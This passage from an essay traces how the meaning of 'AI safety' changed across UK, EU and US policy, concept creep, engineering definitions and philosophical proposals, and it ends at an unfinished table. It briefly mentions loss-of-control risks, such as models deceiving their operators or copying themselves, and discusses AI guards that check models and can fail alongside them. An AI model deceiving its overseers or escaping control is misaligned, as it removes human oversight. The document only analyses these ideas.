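Governments began with a broader list of dangers. For the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the UK Government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks* described what the most advanced general-purpose models could do and what might go wrong. It sorted the risks into three groups:

- Societal harms included a degraded information environment, disruption of the labour market, and bias.
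- Misuse covered dangerous science, cyberattacks and disinformation campaigns.
- Loss of control included people gradually handing decisions over to AI systems.

The paper had less authority than its later citations suggest. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published it with a note that it did not represent government policy. The summit's planned scope was narrower than the paper's. According to *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the meeting would focus on misuse and loss of control, building on work that bodies such as the OECD were already doing on other harms. The delegates also discussed other subjects. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists unexpected capabilities and the spread of AI through society among the main topics.

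The institute that Britain set up after the summit had a wider remit. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, said it would explore everything from bias and misinformation to the most extreme risks, according to a later article in The Independent. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gave its mission as minimising "surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI, and set out four areas for testing: whether models could help criminals and terrorists, societal harms such as biased outputs and invasions of privacy, "system safety and security", and abilities that might lead to loss of control, such as models deceiving their operators or copying themselves.

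Leveson's field was also called "system safety", but in the institute's plan "system safety and security" was mostly about whether a model's safeguards would withstand people trying to break them, which would count as security in the older vocabulary. The plan explicitly covered both safety and security, and it ruled out designating any system as "safe". An engineer working to IEC 61508 has to decide whether the remaining risk is tolerable, but the institute would only report its findings and leave release decisions to others.

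The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers many kinds of harm but uses "safety" much as an engineer would. Its first article lists "health, safety, fundamental rights" as things to protect, which separates rights from safety. The Act defines a safety component, roughly, as one that performs a safety function or whose failure endangers people's health and safety or property. AI that controls a lift's brakes can count as high-risk because it may injure somebody, while AI that sorts job applications counts as high-risk mainly because it may violate applicants' rights.

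The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, uses the word "safety" differently. Its "Safety and Security" chapter applies only to companies whose models are powerful enough to pose what the EU's AI Act calls systemic risk. These companies must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for others, including risks to fundamental rights. The chapter separates safety measures, such as training a model to refuse certain requests, from security measures, which protect the model against theft. Companies must decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable before they proceed. A safety engineer would recognize that step, although here each company writes its own criteria.

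The summit also led to a series of scientific reports chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The first International AI Safety Report, in January 2025, divided risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malfunctions included unreliable answers, bias and loss of control, and systemic risks ranged from unemployment to breaches of privacy and copyright. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) kept the three groups but put fewer risks in them. According to *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, a summary by the International Institute for Sustainable Development, malfunctions now cover only reliability and loss of control, while systemic risks cover work and human autonomy. The second report concentrates on what it calls emerging risks, which CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*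 explains as risks linked to the most capable systems. Bias may have been dropped for that reason, since much simpler systems can also be biased.

| Text | Bias | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| UK summit paper, 2023 | A societal harm | A group of its own |
| UK institute's plan, 2023 | Tested under "societal impacts" | Tested separately |
| First international report, January 2025 | A malfunction | A malfunction |
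| EU code, July 2025 | Not among the four named risks | One of the four |
| Second international report, 2026 | No heading of its own | A malfunction |

The international reports classify both reliability problems and loss of control as malfunctions, so a chatbot that invents a legal case is in the same group as a system that escapes human control. In the older taxonomy, both would be failures, but only the escape would clearly be a catastrophic failure.

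### "Security" in, "safety" out

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The UK Government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the new name would reflect a focus on serious risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute also gained a team to research criminal misuse jointly with the Home Office. Kyle (2025) gave the same reason for the new name in a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee ten days later.

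The announcement also ruled out a focus on "bias or freedom of speech", yet it quoted Kyle as saying the institute's work "won't change". The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. That may accurately describe the staff's work, but it doesn't fit the 2023 plan, which included biased outputs and discrimination in one of the four areas for testing. So either the institute had never done much of that work or it was now going to stop. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, was "deeply concerned", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*.

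Loss of control remained a concern after the change of name to "security". In a ministerial statement of 24 February, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Monday 24th February 2025* (2025), the government cited Bengio's first report and warned that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them. The word "security" makes some sense here, because a model that ignores its instructions can be treated like an intruder, but it fits less well when a model does damage by following bad instructions exactly.

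The US government gave different reasons when it announced on 3 June 2025 that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained of "censorship and regulations" in the name of national security and promised that these standards would no longer limit innovators. The centre would focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It would also test foreign models for hidden backdoors and resist what the department considered burdensome regulation abroad.

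Lutnick's complaint about regulation was weak, since the old institute had no power to regulate and worked with companies through voluntary agreements, as its successor would. His use of the word "censorship" better shows how the meaning of safety had changed. Once people thought of a safe model as one that declines to write certain things, a politician could present AI safety as a restriction on speech, a charge that would make no sense against aircraft engineering. The British government's decision to mention freedom of speech alongside bias suggests that it also associated AI safety with limits on speech.

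Both governments also wanted faster growth. Kyle presented the new name as part of "helping us to unleash AI and grow the economy". Days earlier, the US vice-president, J. D. Vance, had told an AI summit in Paris that he had come to talk about opportunity rather than safety. Fortune (2025) wrote that Kyle's remarks struck "a very similar note". In an opinion piece, Carvao (2025) described the American change as a turn from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and global competitiveness. The centre's list of tasks only partly supports this description, because it includes helping American companies but still includes testing models for dangerous abilities.

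### The return of control

By late 2026 both governments were paying more attention to advanced systems, though the United States did so largely without using the word "safety". In June 2026 President Trump signed an order asking companies to let the government examine frontier models for up to 30 days before release, according to *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (Cameron, 2026). In September the White House issued another order, on "super intelligence", together with an industry accord. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that the vice-president still preferred working with companies to regulating them. By November the American centre had another name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The name included a term long associated with warnings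 of catastrophe, but still not "safety". Journalists continued to use the word, and the headline of PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) calls the body a "U.S. center for AI safety".

In Britain the word returned to the centre of policy while the institute kept "Security" in its name. On 30 November 2026 the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) set out Andy Burnham's case for an international agreement on AI safety, the "Manchester Compact". Burnham's core principle was that humans must always retain control over AI systems, and he warned that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement. He proposed four guardrails:

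- People can make AI do what they want, notice when it goes wrong, and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- The public can trust that AI serves good purposes, such as medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Control and misuse were also the two subjects of the 2023 summit. Burnham's guardrails do not mention bias, which the institute had been asked to test for in 2023 and to leave alone in 2025. The last guardrail, a promise that AI will be "a force for good, not harm", is so vague that it could cover bias or almost anything else.

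The government also published a letter in which the AI Security Institute (2026) briefed Burnham on the growing risks. The Straits Times reported in *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) that the institute considered current safety methods to have "significant limitations", with no reliable proof that they would work for more powerful systems. This sense of safety is much closer to a safety engineer's than to the one used to label a chatbot's reply, because it concerns whether there are good grounds for trusting a system, as in the old definition of dependability.

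### Concept creep

*Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) gives the fullest account of how the meaning of safety widened. The idea of concept creep comes from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who argued in 2016 that the meanings of words for harm tend to widen over time. In the 1970s, for example, psychologists used "bullying" for intentional, repeated aggression by a stronger child against a weaker one. The word later spread *horizontally* to new kinds of behaviour, such as shunning a colleague at work, and *vertically* to milder behaviour, such as a single unkind act.

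Fearnley and Habli start from the engineering definition of safety used in IEC 61508. They argue that "AI safety" spread horizontally from there to two new kinds of concern. One is systemic injustice, such as biased hiring or damage to democracy, for which they cite the summit paper and the British institute's plan. The other is existential risk, including the loss of people's ability to shape their own future. They argue that safety also spread vertically, from death, injury and severe psychological trauma to milder harms such as anxiety, loneliness and dependence on a chatbot. They cite researchers who wanted safety tests to include offensive language or users' emotional wellbeing.

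The vertical change is probably the easiest to accept, since a chatbot, unlike a faulty brake, can flatter someone into depending on it. But two pieces of the evidence are weaker than they look. Fearnley and Habli cite *EmoAgent* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) as finding that more than 34.4% of participants deteriorated after regular conversations with character-based chatbots, but those participants were simulated users played by language models. The study still shows researchers treating mental health as a safety problem, but not how often chatbots harm people. Fearnley and Habli also quote the EU AI Act's ban on manipulation that causes "physical or psychological harm", but those words come from the 2021 proposal. The law as adopted is a poor example of a falling threshold because it requires "significant harm", though this may include serious harm to psychological health.

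Fearnley and Habli's horizontal account fits the dates poorly for existential risk. In 2011, Bostrom and Yudkowsky were already writing about whether human-level AI would operate safely, so existential risk was not a late addition to an engineering term that AI researchers shared. Fearnley and Habli acknowledge in a footnote that they are partly comparing safety in general with AI safety. For existential risk, that comparison mostly shows that two communities used the same word. Their account works better for injustice, because fairness research had its own name and conference before governments began to list bias as a safety concern. They rely on quotations, mostly from recent documents, rather than on year-by-year counts of how people used the word.

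### Technical change or politics

Fearnley and Habli attribute the wider meaning of safety mainly to technical change. AI systems became more complex and adaptable, held conversations with people, and reached enormous numbers of users. They could therefore do new kinds of harm, and the concept of safety grew to include those harms. This explains the content policies well, since a rule about giving instructions for making a nerve agent became necessary only when a machine could give them to anyone who asked.

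Chatbots are a weaker explanation for the inclusion of bias, which was causing harm before they appeared. By 2017, Amazon had already abandoned an experimental hiring tool that marked women down. In 2023, however, governments were creating institutions with "AI safety" in their names, and the definition would affect what those institutions worked on. The Ada Lovelace Institute said so openly in a 2023 report that Birtwistle co-wrote. The report urged the UK government to adopt an "expansive" definition for the summit and its new taskforce, covering accidents, misuse, harm to social structures and harm in the supply chain, such as poor working conditions. *Risk of What?* (Fearnley, Cairns and Stoneham, 2025) also describes growing pressure from governments and researchers to widen the term. A group that wants resources for a problem has good reason to get it classed as safety, just as, in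 Krueger's history of the term, people worried about extinction had reason to include car crashes.

Technical change alone can't explain the reversals of 2025 either. Models were becoming more capable and reaching more people, so if technical change were the cause, the meaning of safety should have widened further. Instead, both governments narrowed what their institutes worked on, and neither offered evidence that biased systems had become less harmful. Both had come to power since the Bletchley summit, and they cited security, growth and, in the American case, opposition to regulation.

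Fearnley and Habli call the scope of safety "inherently political" and describe its expansion as both a symptom of a field struggling with new technology and a tool in contests over resources. Judging by the record since 2023, politics played a larger part than their main argument gives it, especially in deciding what gets called safety. Technology seems to matter more for which dangers governments take seriously. By late 2026 Burnham had said AI was advancing much faster than anyone had expected, and the British and American governments both wanted to examine the most capable models, though only Britain called that work AI safety.

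## The view that safety should keep its engineering meaning

In November 2018 someone on a mailing list for system safety engineers posted a link to the website of a researcher in "AI safety". Peter Ladkin, another member, doubted that the subject had much to do with safety as engineers understood it. In *AI and safety*, Ladkin (2018) quoted the researcher's summary of the field. In the short term it covered problems such as data poisoning (corrupting the examples a model learns from), biased models, and models nobody can interpret. In the medium term it covered preventing unwanted side effects and keeping more powerful systems under control, and in the long term, aligning superintelligent machines with human values. Ladkin found nothing connecting these problems with harm to people, property or the environment. He wondered whether the researcher was really talking about reliability, "the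 usual confusion" that safety engineers had been pointing out for three decades.

Ladkin was only partly right about reliability, because the summary also listed training set inference, in which an outsider works out what data a model learned from. That is a breach of confidentiality, which the older vocabulary classes as a security problem. His point about harm is stronger, because the researcher had listed things that can go wrong with a model without explaining who would get hurt, or how.

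Engineers who share Ladkin's view have since argued more fully that safety belongs to a system in use, that it concerns harm, and that most of what machine learning researchers call safety is the reliability of a model's outputs. In *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, Habli (2024) defines AI safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI". By "use" he means the algorithm in its technical, physical and social setting. If a model helps doctors diagnose patients, its setting includes whether the doctors can spot its biases and whether the hospital relies on it because it is short of staff, neither of which a test of the model alone would reveal.

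### Reliable outputs and safe systems

Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology applied this view to the first International AI Safety Report within days of its publication. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) begins with the report's glossary, in which Bengio and his co-authors defined a system as one or more models combined with components such as a user interface or a content filter, and safety as the avoidance of harmful outputs. This definition of a system leaves out users, operators and working procedures. If the system is defined this narrowly, the only available remedies are a better model and a better filter. Under a wider definition, an organisation can also train its operators, change its procedures or ban a particular use.

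Dobbe then distinguishes safety from reliability. Researchers can measure reliability, unlike safety, on the model alone. Bengio's group had concluded that no current method could reliably prevent even overtly unsafe outputs. Dobbe treats this as a finding about the reliability of models, and he cites Leveson's argument that high reliability is neither sufficient nor necessary for safety.

His example of a reliable system that does harm is facial recognition, which has become steadily more accurate. People who want to marginalise a group do more harm with a system that identifies faces without error than with one that makes mistakes.

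His example of an unreliable component in a safe system is weather prediction for aviation. AI models help with it, and they are sometimes wrong. A wrong forecast may cost money, but it rarely endangers anyone, because crews can correct it with real-time measurements and have trained for sudden changes in the weather. Suppose that a forecast misses a dangerous storm on 1 flight in 1,000, and that the crew then fails to notice 1 in 10,000 of the storms it missed. The aircraft flies into a storm unawares on

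$$\frac{1}{1{,}000}\times\frac{1}{10{,}000}=\frac{1}{10{,}000{,}000}$$

of its flights. With a forecast ten times worse, the figure is still only one in a million. With a forecast ten times better and no way to notice a storm in the air, it is one in 10,000.

The weather example is convincing, but it doesn't fully support the slogan. The forecast can be unreliable only because the crew and its instruments are very reliable. The facial recognition example works only if marginalisation counts as a harm and deliberate abuse counts as a safety problem. Habli, for one, classes malicious harm as a security event. Dobbe combines the engineers' idea of a system with a broader idea of harm than many engineers use.

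He also objects to the term "unintended harm", which Bengio's group used for the results of malfunctions. A user may be surprised when a chatbot invents a fact, but its developers know that it sometimes will, so they can foresee the harm. Calling the harm unintended risks making the user a "moral crumple zone", the researcher Madeleine Elish's term for a person who takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent.

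According to Dobbe, if developers can't rule out unsafe outputs, the people who deploy the model can either prevent those outputs from doing damage or stop using the model for that job. He calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron. For safety-critical work he would often prefer simpler models, depending on how well engineering methods can cope with general-purpose ones.

### Three concrete problems in practice

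In the earlier *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) tested the machine learning vocabulary against real failures. They took three of the five problems that Amodei and colleagues had described in 2016 and matched each with systems that organisations had built.

Raji and Dobbe illustrate safe exploration with two fatal car crashes. In May 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot hit a lorry near Williston, Florida, after failing to distinguish the lorry's white side from the sky. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona. Both companies were using data from public roads to improve their software, and Raji and Dobbe argue that the software was therefore bound to make mistakes. The safeguards against those mistakes also failed. Uber's test driver was looking at a phone, and managers rarely checked on drivers' behaviour, though they could have.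 The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, criticised the company's "inadequate safety culture". The Tesla driver could have braked, but the board found that the driver had relied too heavily on Autopilot and that the car's use of the steering wheel to check whether the driver was attentive was ineffective.

The 2016 category is about which actions a learning program tries, so it doesn't cover the managers who didn't supervise or the driver who misunderstood what the car could do. But the category fits Uber's car only loosely, because the car was collecting data for engineers to use later rather than taking risks in order to learn from them. Amodei and colleagues could fairly reply that they were writing about a different problem.

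Raji and Dobbe's example of negative side effects is the Netflix Prize, a contest in which outsiders used subscribers' records to improve the company's film recommendations. A class action lawsuit accused Netflix of exposing private information. Amodei's cleaning robot knocks over a vase because the designer forgot to mention the vase. Netflix, however, made a choice that benefited the company and put its subscribers at risk, and Raji and Dobbe question whether it would have backed down if American law did not protect video records so strongly. They also point to harms that occur before a model makes any decision, such as harm to badly paid workers who label disturbing images.

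Raji and Dobbe's example for scalable oversight, which concerns objectives that take a lot of effort to check, is IBM's Watson at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston. The hospital spent $62 million over five years on a tool for recommending treatments. Privacy laws kept the tool from using patients' records, so it drew on official guidelines and journal articles, and its advice was often too general to help. It also adapted slowly. In 2018 American regulators approved a new kind of cancer drug based on results from 55 patients, four of whom had lung cancer. Experts revised the lung cancer guidelines, but four cases were too few to change Watson's recommendations. Scalable oversight focuses on the effort that supervision takes, whereas Raji and Dobbe blame the choice of task and data. Watson did better with genetic data, which laboratories record consistently. They also imply that the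 slow response to the new drug helped end the hospital's project, which can't be right because the hospital had dropped Watson by 2017.

Three hand-picked problems can't show how often organisations, rather than algorithms, are to blame, but the car crashes are good evidence that describing only the software can miss most of what went wrong. The other two cases give less support to a strict engineering meaning of safety. Doctors never trusted Watson enough to use it on patients, and the Netflix case was a breach of privacy, which Avižienis and colleagues would have placed under security.

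### Safe use of AI

If safety belongs to the whole system, engineers may be able to build a safe system around a model they don't trust. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) call this "safe use of AI" and contrast it with "safe AI", the attempt to make the model itself trustworthy. They think the field has mistakenly drifted towards safe AI.

Their two-page position paper arranges systems by how much of the work AI does. In a driverless car, AI may handle only perception. Engineers can treat that part as a black box and have a separate component, a guard, check it while the car is driving. Rushby had similarly proposed in 1988 that a simple program check the balance of a cargo plane loaded by an expert system. When a system has one definite purpose, such as logistics, engineers can also list the ways it might do harm and work out how dependable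 each part has to be.

General-purpose language models with little software around them are at the far end, and people use them for almost any office task. Correct answers are hard to specify in advance, so the guard will probably need AI as well. A model can also cause harm by competently doing what a user asks, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Bloomfield and Rushby still want external checks here, arguing that training can suppress a model's harmful outputs but will always leave a huge number of individually rare defects.

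Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that engineers should stop trying to align models, which is hard to reconcile with their remark that improving models from the inside is "welcome and necessary". Guards also have a weakness, since an AI guard may make the same mistakes as the model it checks. If a model and its guard each miss 1 dangerous case in 100 independently, both will miss 1 in 10,000. If they miss the same cases, both will miss 1 in 100, and the guard adds nothing. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore ask for guards that differ from the model and are demonstrably more reliable. If the guard is an AI model, somebody has to make it trustworthy, so "safe use" partly depends on "safe AI".

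### The charge of co-option

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the power of technology companies, thinks the problem is worse than confusion. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and West (2025) accuse AI companies and AI safety organisations of "safety revisionism", meaning that they keep the terms of safety engineering but replace its methods with weaker ones. The paper is mainly about military uses of AI.

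Their first example is the word "safety", which they say has become confused with alignment. An aligned model does what its developers intend. It can still do damage while doing exactly that, so evidence of alignment is not enough to show that it is safe.

The second example is "safety case". Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework described using a safety case to set a target for a model's robustness. Khlaaf and West say this gets the order wrong. In their view, society should first decide how much risk it will tolerate, and a safety case should then be the argument that a particular system stays within that limit. They take this principle from Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped to found modern risk analysis. Starr proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about one death a year for every 10,000 people. He thought that in a democracy, technologists should estimate risks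 and leave others to decide which are acceptable. AI companies' frameworks included claims that a model would not cause "large-scale catastrophe", but Khlaaf and West say the frameworks did not define "catastrophe" or give a number comparable to Starr's.

The meaning of "red-teaming" has changed too. In cybersecurity it means staging a realistic attack to test whether an organisation can detect and respond to it. AI companies use the term for probing a model for harmful output and then adjusting the safeguards.

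Khlaaf and West give two reasons why the wording matters. Officials who manage risk in the armed forces may hear "safety case" and assume a system has met the usual military standard. The change in meaning also makes safety easier to dismiss. In his Paris speech, Vance said the AI future would be won by building things such as reliable power plants, not by "hand-wringing about safety." Khlaaf and West reply that safety engineering helps make power plants reliable.

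The charge of co-option is more convincing for "safety case" than for "safety". A safety case had an established technical meaning, and some regulators approve systems based on one, so a company that uses the term loosely can gain credibility it hasn't earned. Engineers never had the same claim to the word "safety". Weld and Etzioni were using it for software agents in 1994, when there was no arms race for it to justify. Khlaaf and West accept that some of the weakening may be inadvertent, and the frameworks they quote show how companies use these terms but not why.

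### Harms the engineering meaning may miss

System safety developed around machines that could injure people and damage property, so one objection is that its idea of harm is too narrow for AI. The problem arises even with cars. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) points out that ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, defines harm as physical injury to people, and hazards as the result of malfunctions. A second standard, ISO 21448, adds hazards from incomplete requirements and from the limits of sensors, but neither standard was written with stationary cars in mind.

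When robotaxis in San Francisco met situations their software could not handle, they sometimes stopped in the road and blocked emergency crews. The city's responders reported at least 55 cases of interference, and the fire department later counted 74. Nobody definitively showed that any of these cases caused an injury, but a car that stops to avoid a crash, as its designers intended, still puts lives at risk when it delays a fire engine.

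This example can still fit the engineering meaning, because the harm is physical. The designers treated the car as the whole system when they should have included the street. Koopman and Widen also imagine driverless cars that halve total road deaths but double pedestrian deaths, which is harder to reconcile with that meaning. If 100 people a year used to die, 15 of them pedestrians, the new figures would be 50 and 30. An engineer who adds up the risks would call this a great improvement, but pedestrians might not. Koopman and Widen would therefore define acceptable safety as meeting a set of constraints, including limits on who bears the risk, and would count "negative societal externalities" as losses.

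Other engineers worry about where such widening would stop. Habli and McDermid (2024), in *AI Safety*, ask whether their profession can realistically take on AI's less tangible harms. Fearnley and colleagues, who include Habli and McDermid, propose adding psychological harm but leaving out "systemic" harms such as discrimination and the erosion of democracy. They base this on what safety methods can handle. For an abusive reply from a chatbot, an analyst can draw a "bow-tie" diagram with the reply in the middle, causes such as too little monitoring by developers on the left, and consequences such as a user's distress on the right. The analyst then adds barriers on each side, such as adversarial testing before the event. The erosion of democracy takes years and also depends on politics, culture and the economy, so Fearnley and colleagues doubt that anyone could estimate the risk in this way.

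Psychological harm can also lead to physical harm. They cite a study of Dora, an automated assistant that holds clinical consultations with National Health Service patients by phone. If Dora takes all the easy cases, clinicians will see only the difficult ones and may burn out sooner, and exhausted clinicians make more mistakes.

This is a sensible reason for not making safety engineers responsible for preventing discrimination, since they have no special skill in it. It is a weaker reason for saying that discrimination has nothing to do with safety, because the limits of a method don't determine which harms are real. A patient who goes untreated because a model is biased suffers physically, and would count as harmed even under ISO 26262's definition.

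### Which engineering meaning

Experts also disagree about what the engineering meaning is. The safety theorist Erik Hollnagel has proposed defining safety as a condition in which as many things as possible go right. Leveson (2026), in *Safety-III*, objects that a chemical plant can go right by meeting its daily production quota while releasing more toxic waste. She defines safety as freedom from unacceptable losses, and leaves it to the system's stakeholders to identify those losses.

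The engineering meaning of safety can be broad. In the slides for *A True Sociotechnical Approach to Safety in Complex Systems*, Leveson counts damage to a company's reputation, legal trouble and a delayed product launch as losses, and she includes losses that somebody causes on purpose. A chatbot's libel that got its developer sued would therefore be a safety problem, although it would not be one under ISO 26262's definition of harm.

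| Source | What counts as harm or loss | Who decides what is unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Physical injury to people | Society, through its moral concepts |
| UL 4600, a standard for autonomous vehicles | Injury to people or animals; damage to property or the environment | The authors of the safety case |
| Khlaaf and West | Harm to human lives, the environment and critical assets | The public, through democratic deliberation |
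| Koopman and Widen | All the losses in UL 4600, plus wider costs to society | Stakeholders, through constraints |
| Leveson | Any undesired and unplanned loss, including to reputation | Stakeholders |

Engineers also disagree about risk. Most standards combine the probability of a harm with its severity, but Leveson's newer approach puts little emphasis on probability. Koopman (2025) asks in *What's Missing From Computer-Based System Safety?* what the answer should be when a probability close to zero is multiplied by a catastrophic consequence. A one-in-a-billion chance of killing a billion people gives one expected death, the same as the certain death of one person, but few people would treat the two alike.

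These disagreements weaken the claim that safety depends on context less. Leveson's example is a gun, which someone can fire safely in an empty desert but not in a crowded shopping mall, however reliable the gun is. But engineers disagree about whether biased hiring or a damaged reputation counts as a loss, so a developer that adopted the engineering meaning would still not have a settled answer.

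## The view that safety should cover every harm from AI

Defining safety to cover every harm from AI avoids arguments over which losses count. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) propose that a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from developing or deploying AI systems, whatever the size of the harm or the research method. By this definition, the field includes a study of biased loan decisions, a proposal to license large models, and a philosopher's argument about whether intelligent machines would seek power.

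Harding and Kirk-Giannini, both philosophers, say the definition of "safety" matters because a discipline's boundaries influence what its members read, whom they work with and which of them governments consult. They conclude from their definition that conferences should present research on bias alongside research on catastrophe, that AI companies should not have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams, and that funders should consider projects that never mention extinction.

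### What researchers say and what they do

Many AI safety researchers would probably accept this definition if asked, but Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that these researchers often don't follow it. Harding and Kirk-Giannini distinguish the *manifest* concept of AI safety, which people believe they are using, from the *operative* concept, which determines what they call safety research.

Their evidence for the manifest concept is mixed. They cite *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* as an example, but it treated fairness and abuse as separate problems. Wikipedia's definition fits better, since it includes misuse and "other harmful consequences", though the article adds that the field is particularly concerned with existential risk.

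*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) provides better evidence that researchers treat safety and social harm as separate subjects. Silva and Oduro used language models to sort 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences held between 2020 and 2025. Only 11% of the safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of the ethics papers. Eight of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race. But the sorting rules partly produced this gap. Silva and Oduro deliberately defined safety narrowly and put each paper in only one category. Discrimination and loss of privacy counted as ethics, while misuse and loss of control counted as safety. A paper about a chatbot that discriminates would probably have counted as ethics even if its authors called it safety research.

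### Choosing the best concept

Harding and Kirk-Giannini ask what concept of AI safety it would be best to have, rather than trying to settle the matter by counting how people use the term. Philosophers call this method conceptual engineering. It involves stating what a concept is for, then looking for the definition that best serves those purposes. Feminist philosophers have used a version of it to rethink categories such as gender, with the aim of emancipating people.

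They argue that the concept of AI safety should explain what the field's established research programmes have in common and help to reduce the harm that AI does. They then compare their definition with two narrower ones, one that limits the field to catastrophes from future systems and another that limits it to safety engineering.

Proponents of this view argue that a definition based on catastrophe would arbitrarily exclude much of what everybody already calls AI safety research. People who study adversarial examples, train models on human preferences or examine how models work internally mostly experiment on existing systems, and their techniques aren't specific to any size of harm. Small and large harms can also have the same cause. A language model can write hate speech and explain how to build a bomb because its training text contained both. Some imagined catastrophes are larger versions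 of familiar problems, such as damage to democracy that becomes permanent.

Someone who defines safety as preventing catastrophe could reply that experiments on today's models count as safety research because they will help with future ones. Harding and Kirk-Giannini answer that this assumes the lessons will carry over to more powerful systems. Under this definition, two teams could run the same experiments and only the team that said it was worried about future systems would be doing safety research, which Harding and Kirk-Giannini call gatekeeping.

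Their own definition has a milder form of the same problem, because it also depends on what researchers are trying to do. Suppose that, to prevent accidents, one team makes a model cope better with unusual inputs, and another team makes the same improvement to sell more copies. By their definition, only the first team is doing safety research. But a researcher can aim to prevent harm without accepting any prediction about superintelligence, so it excludes fewer people.

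Harding and Kirk-Giannini's objection to the engineering definition is that some central questions don't call for engineering methods. It would exclude:

- arguments that machines with very different goals would all have reason to acquire resources
- attempts to estimate the risk from machines that seek power
- philosophical work on what alignment should mean
- proposals to license models according to how much computing power their training used

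This objection applies only to a strong version of the engineering view, in which work counts as AI safety only if it uses the methods of safety engineering. Harding and Kirk-Giannini choose that version because a weaker one, in which the two fields share only the aim of reducing harm, would be the same as their own definition. But there are positions in between. Leveson's system safety already extends to institutions and to losses such as a damaged reputation, so a licensing scheme isn't obviously outside it.

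### Which definition would prevent the most harm

For the second purpose, Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine three research communities, one organised around each definition. The community with the widest definition picks projects by how much harm they are likely to prevent. The other two do the same, but consider only projects about future catastrophes or only projects that use engineering methods. The logic of the comparison is simple. Let $P$ be all the projects that aim to reduce harm from AI, $Q$ the smaller set that a narrower definition allows, and $H(S)$ the harm that a set of projects $S$ would prevent. For any fixed budget,

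$$\max_{S \subseteq P} H(S) \;\geq\; \max_{S \subseteq Q} H(S) \quad \text{when } Q \subseteq P.$$

In words, having more projects to choose from can't make the best choice worse.

This is true, but it assumes that the community can tell how much harm each project would prevent. Suppose a funder has to choose between checking a hiring model that will assess 10,000 people next year and studying how to control systems that nobody has built yet. The funder can reasonably estimate how much harm the first project would prevent, but not the second, and might choose the first for that reason alone. A field reserved for preventing catastrophe would protect research whose benefits are hard to estimate, but it might also protect research that has no benefits.

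The comparison also leaves out people outside AI safety who work on harm from AI. Fairness researchers have their own conferences and funders, so bias won't necessarily go unstudied if AI safety ignores it. Harding and Kirk-Giannini make a stronger argument about political influence. When a government sets up an "AI safety" institute or summit, the meaning of the term can determine whom it invites.

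They also consider the worry that a wider field would do less about catastrophe. They reply that work on catastrophe would lose only its automatic priority and would still come first if it prevented the most harm, though they suspect it wouldn't. But someone who thinks human extinction is likely could accept their definition and still spend the whole budget on preventing extinction, so the definition doesn't settle the main disagreement about priorities.

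### How far safety engineers will go

Habli's definition, freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI, is worded almost as broadly. Habli thinks AI safety should be "expansive and specific", covering harms ranging from social bias to physical accidents while building on the specialist methods engineers already use to control physical and psychological harm. But he is defining a property of a system in use, while Harding and Kirk-Giannini are defining a field of research, so the two definitions differ in what they cover.

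Habli requires only that the risk be acceptable, but he asks to whom and given what other considerations. He wants the people affected, or representatives such as regulators, to help decide. Because he refers to the "use" of AI, he leaves out some harm that Harding and Kirk-Giannini include under "development". Habli and McDermid point out that a model might be safe enough to use even if the people who labelled its data worked in poor conditions.

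Definitions of safety also differ on whether to include deliberate harm. Harding and Kirk-Giannini include terrorism, but Habli treats malicious harm as a matter of security. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) similarly defines safety as the avoidance of unintended harm to individuals, environments or institutions. A definition can therefore cover many kinds of victim but exclude deliberate harm. Habli and McDermid warn against relying only on the distinction between accidents and attacks, because an attacker who gets into a power plant's control system can cause an industrial accident.

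To work out how much their profession could take on, Habli and McDermid describe six scenarios and five possible scopes for AI safety, each wider than the last:

| Scenario | Narrowest scope that clearly includes it |
|---|---|
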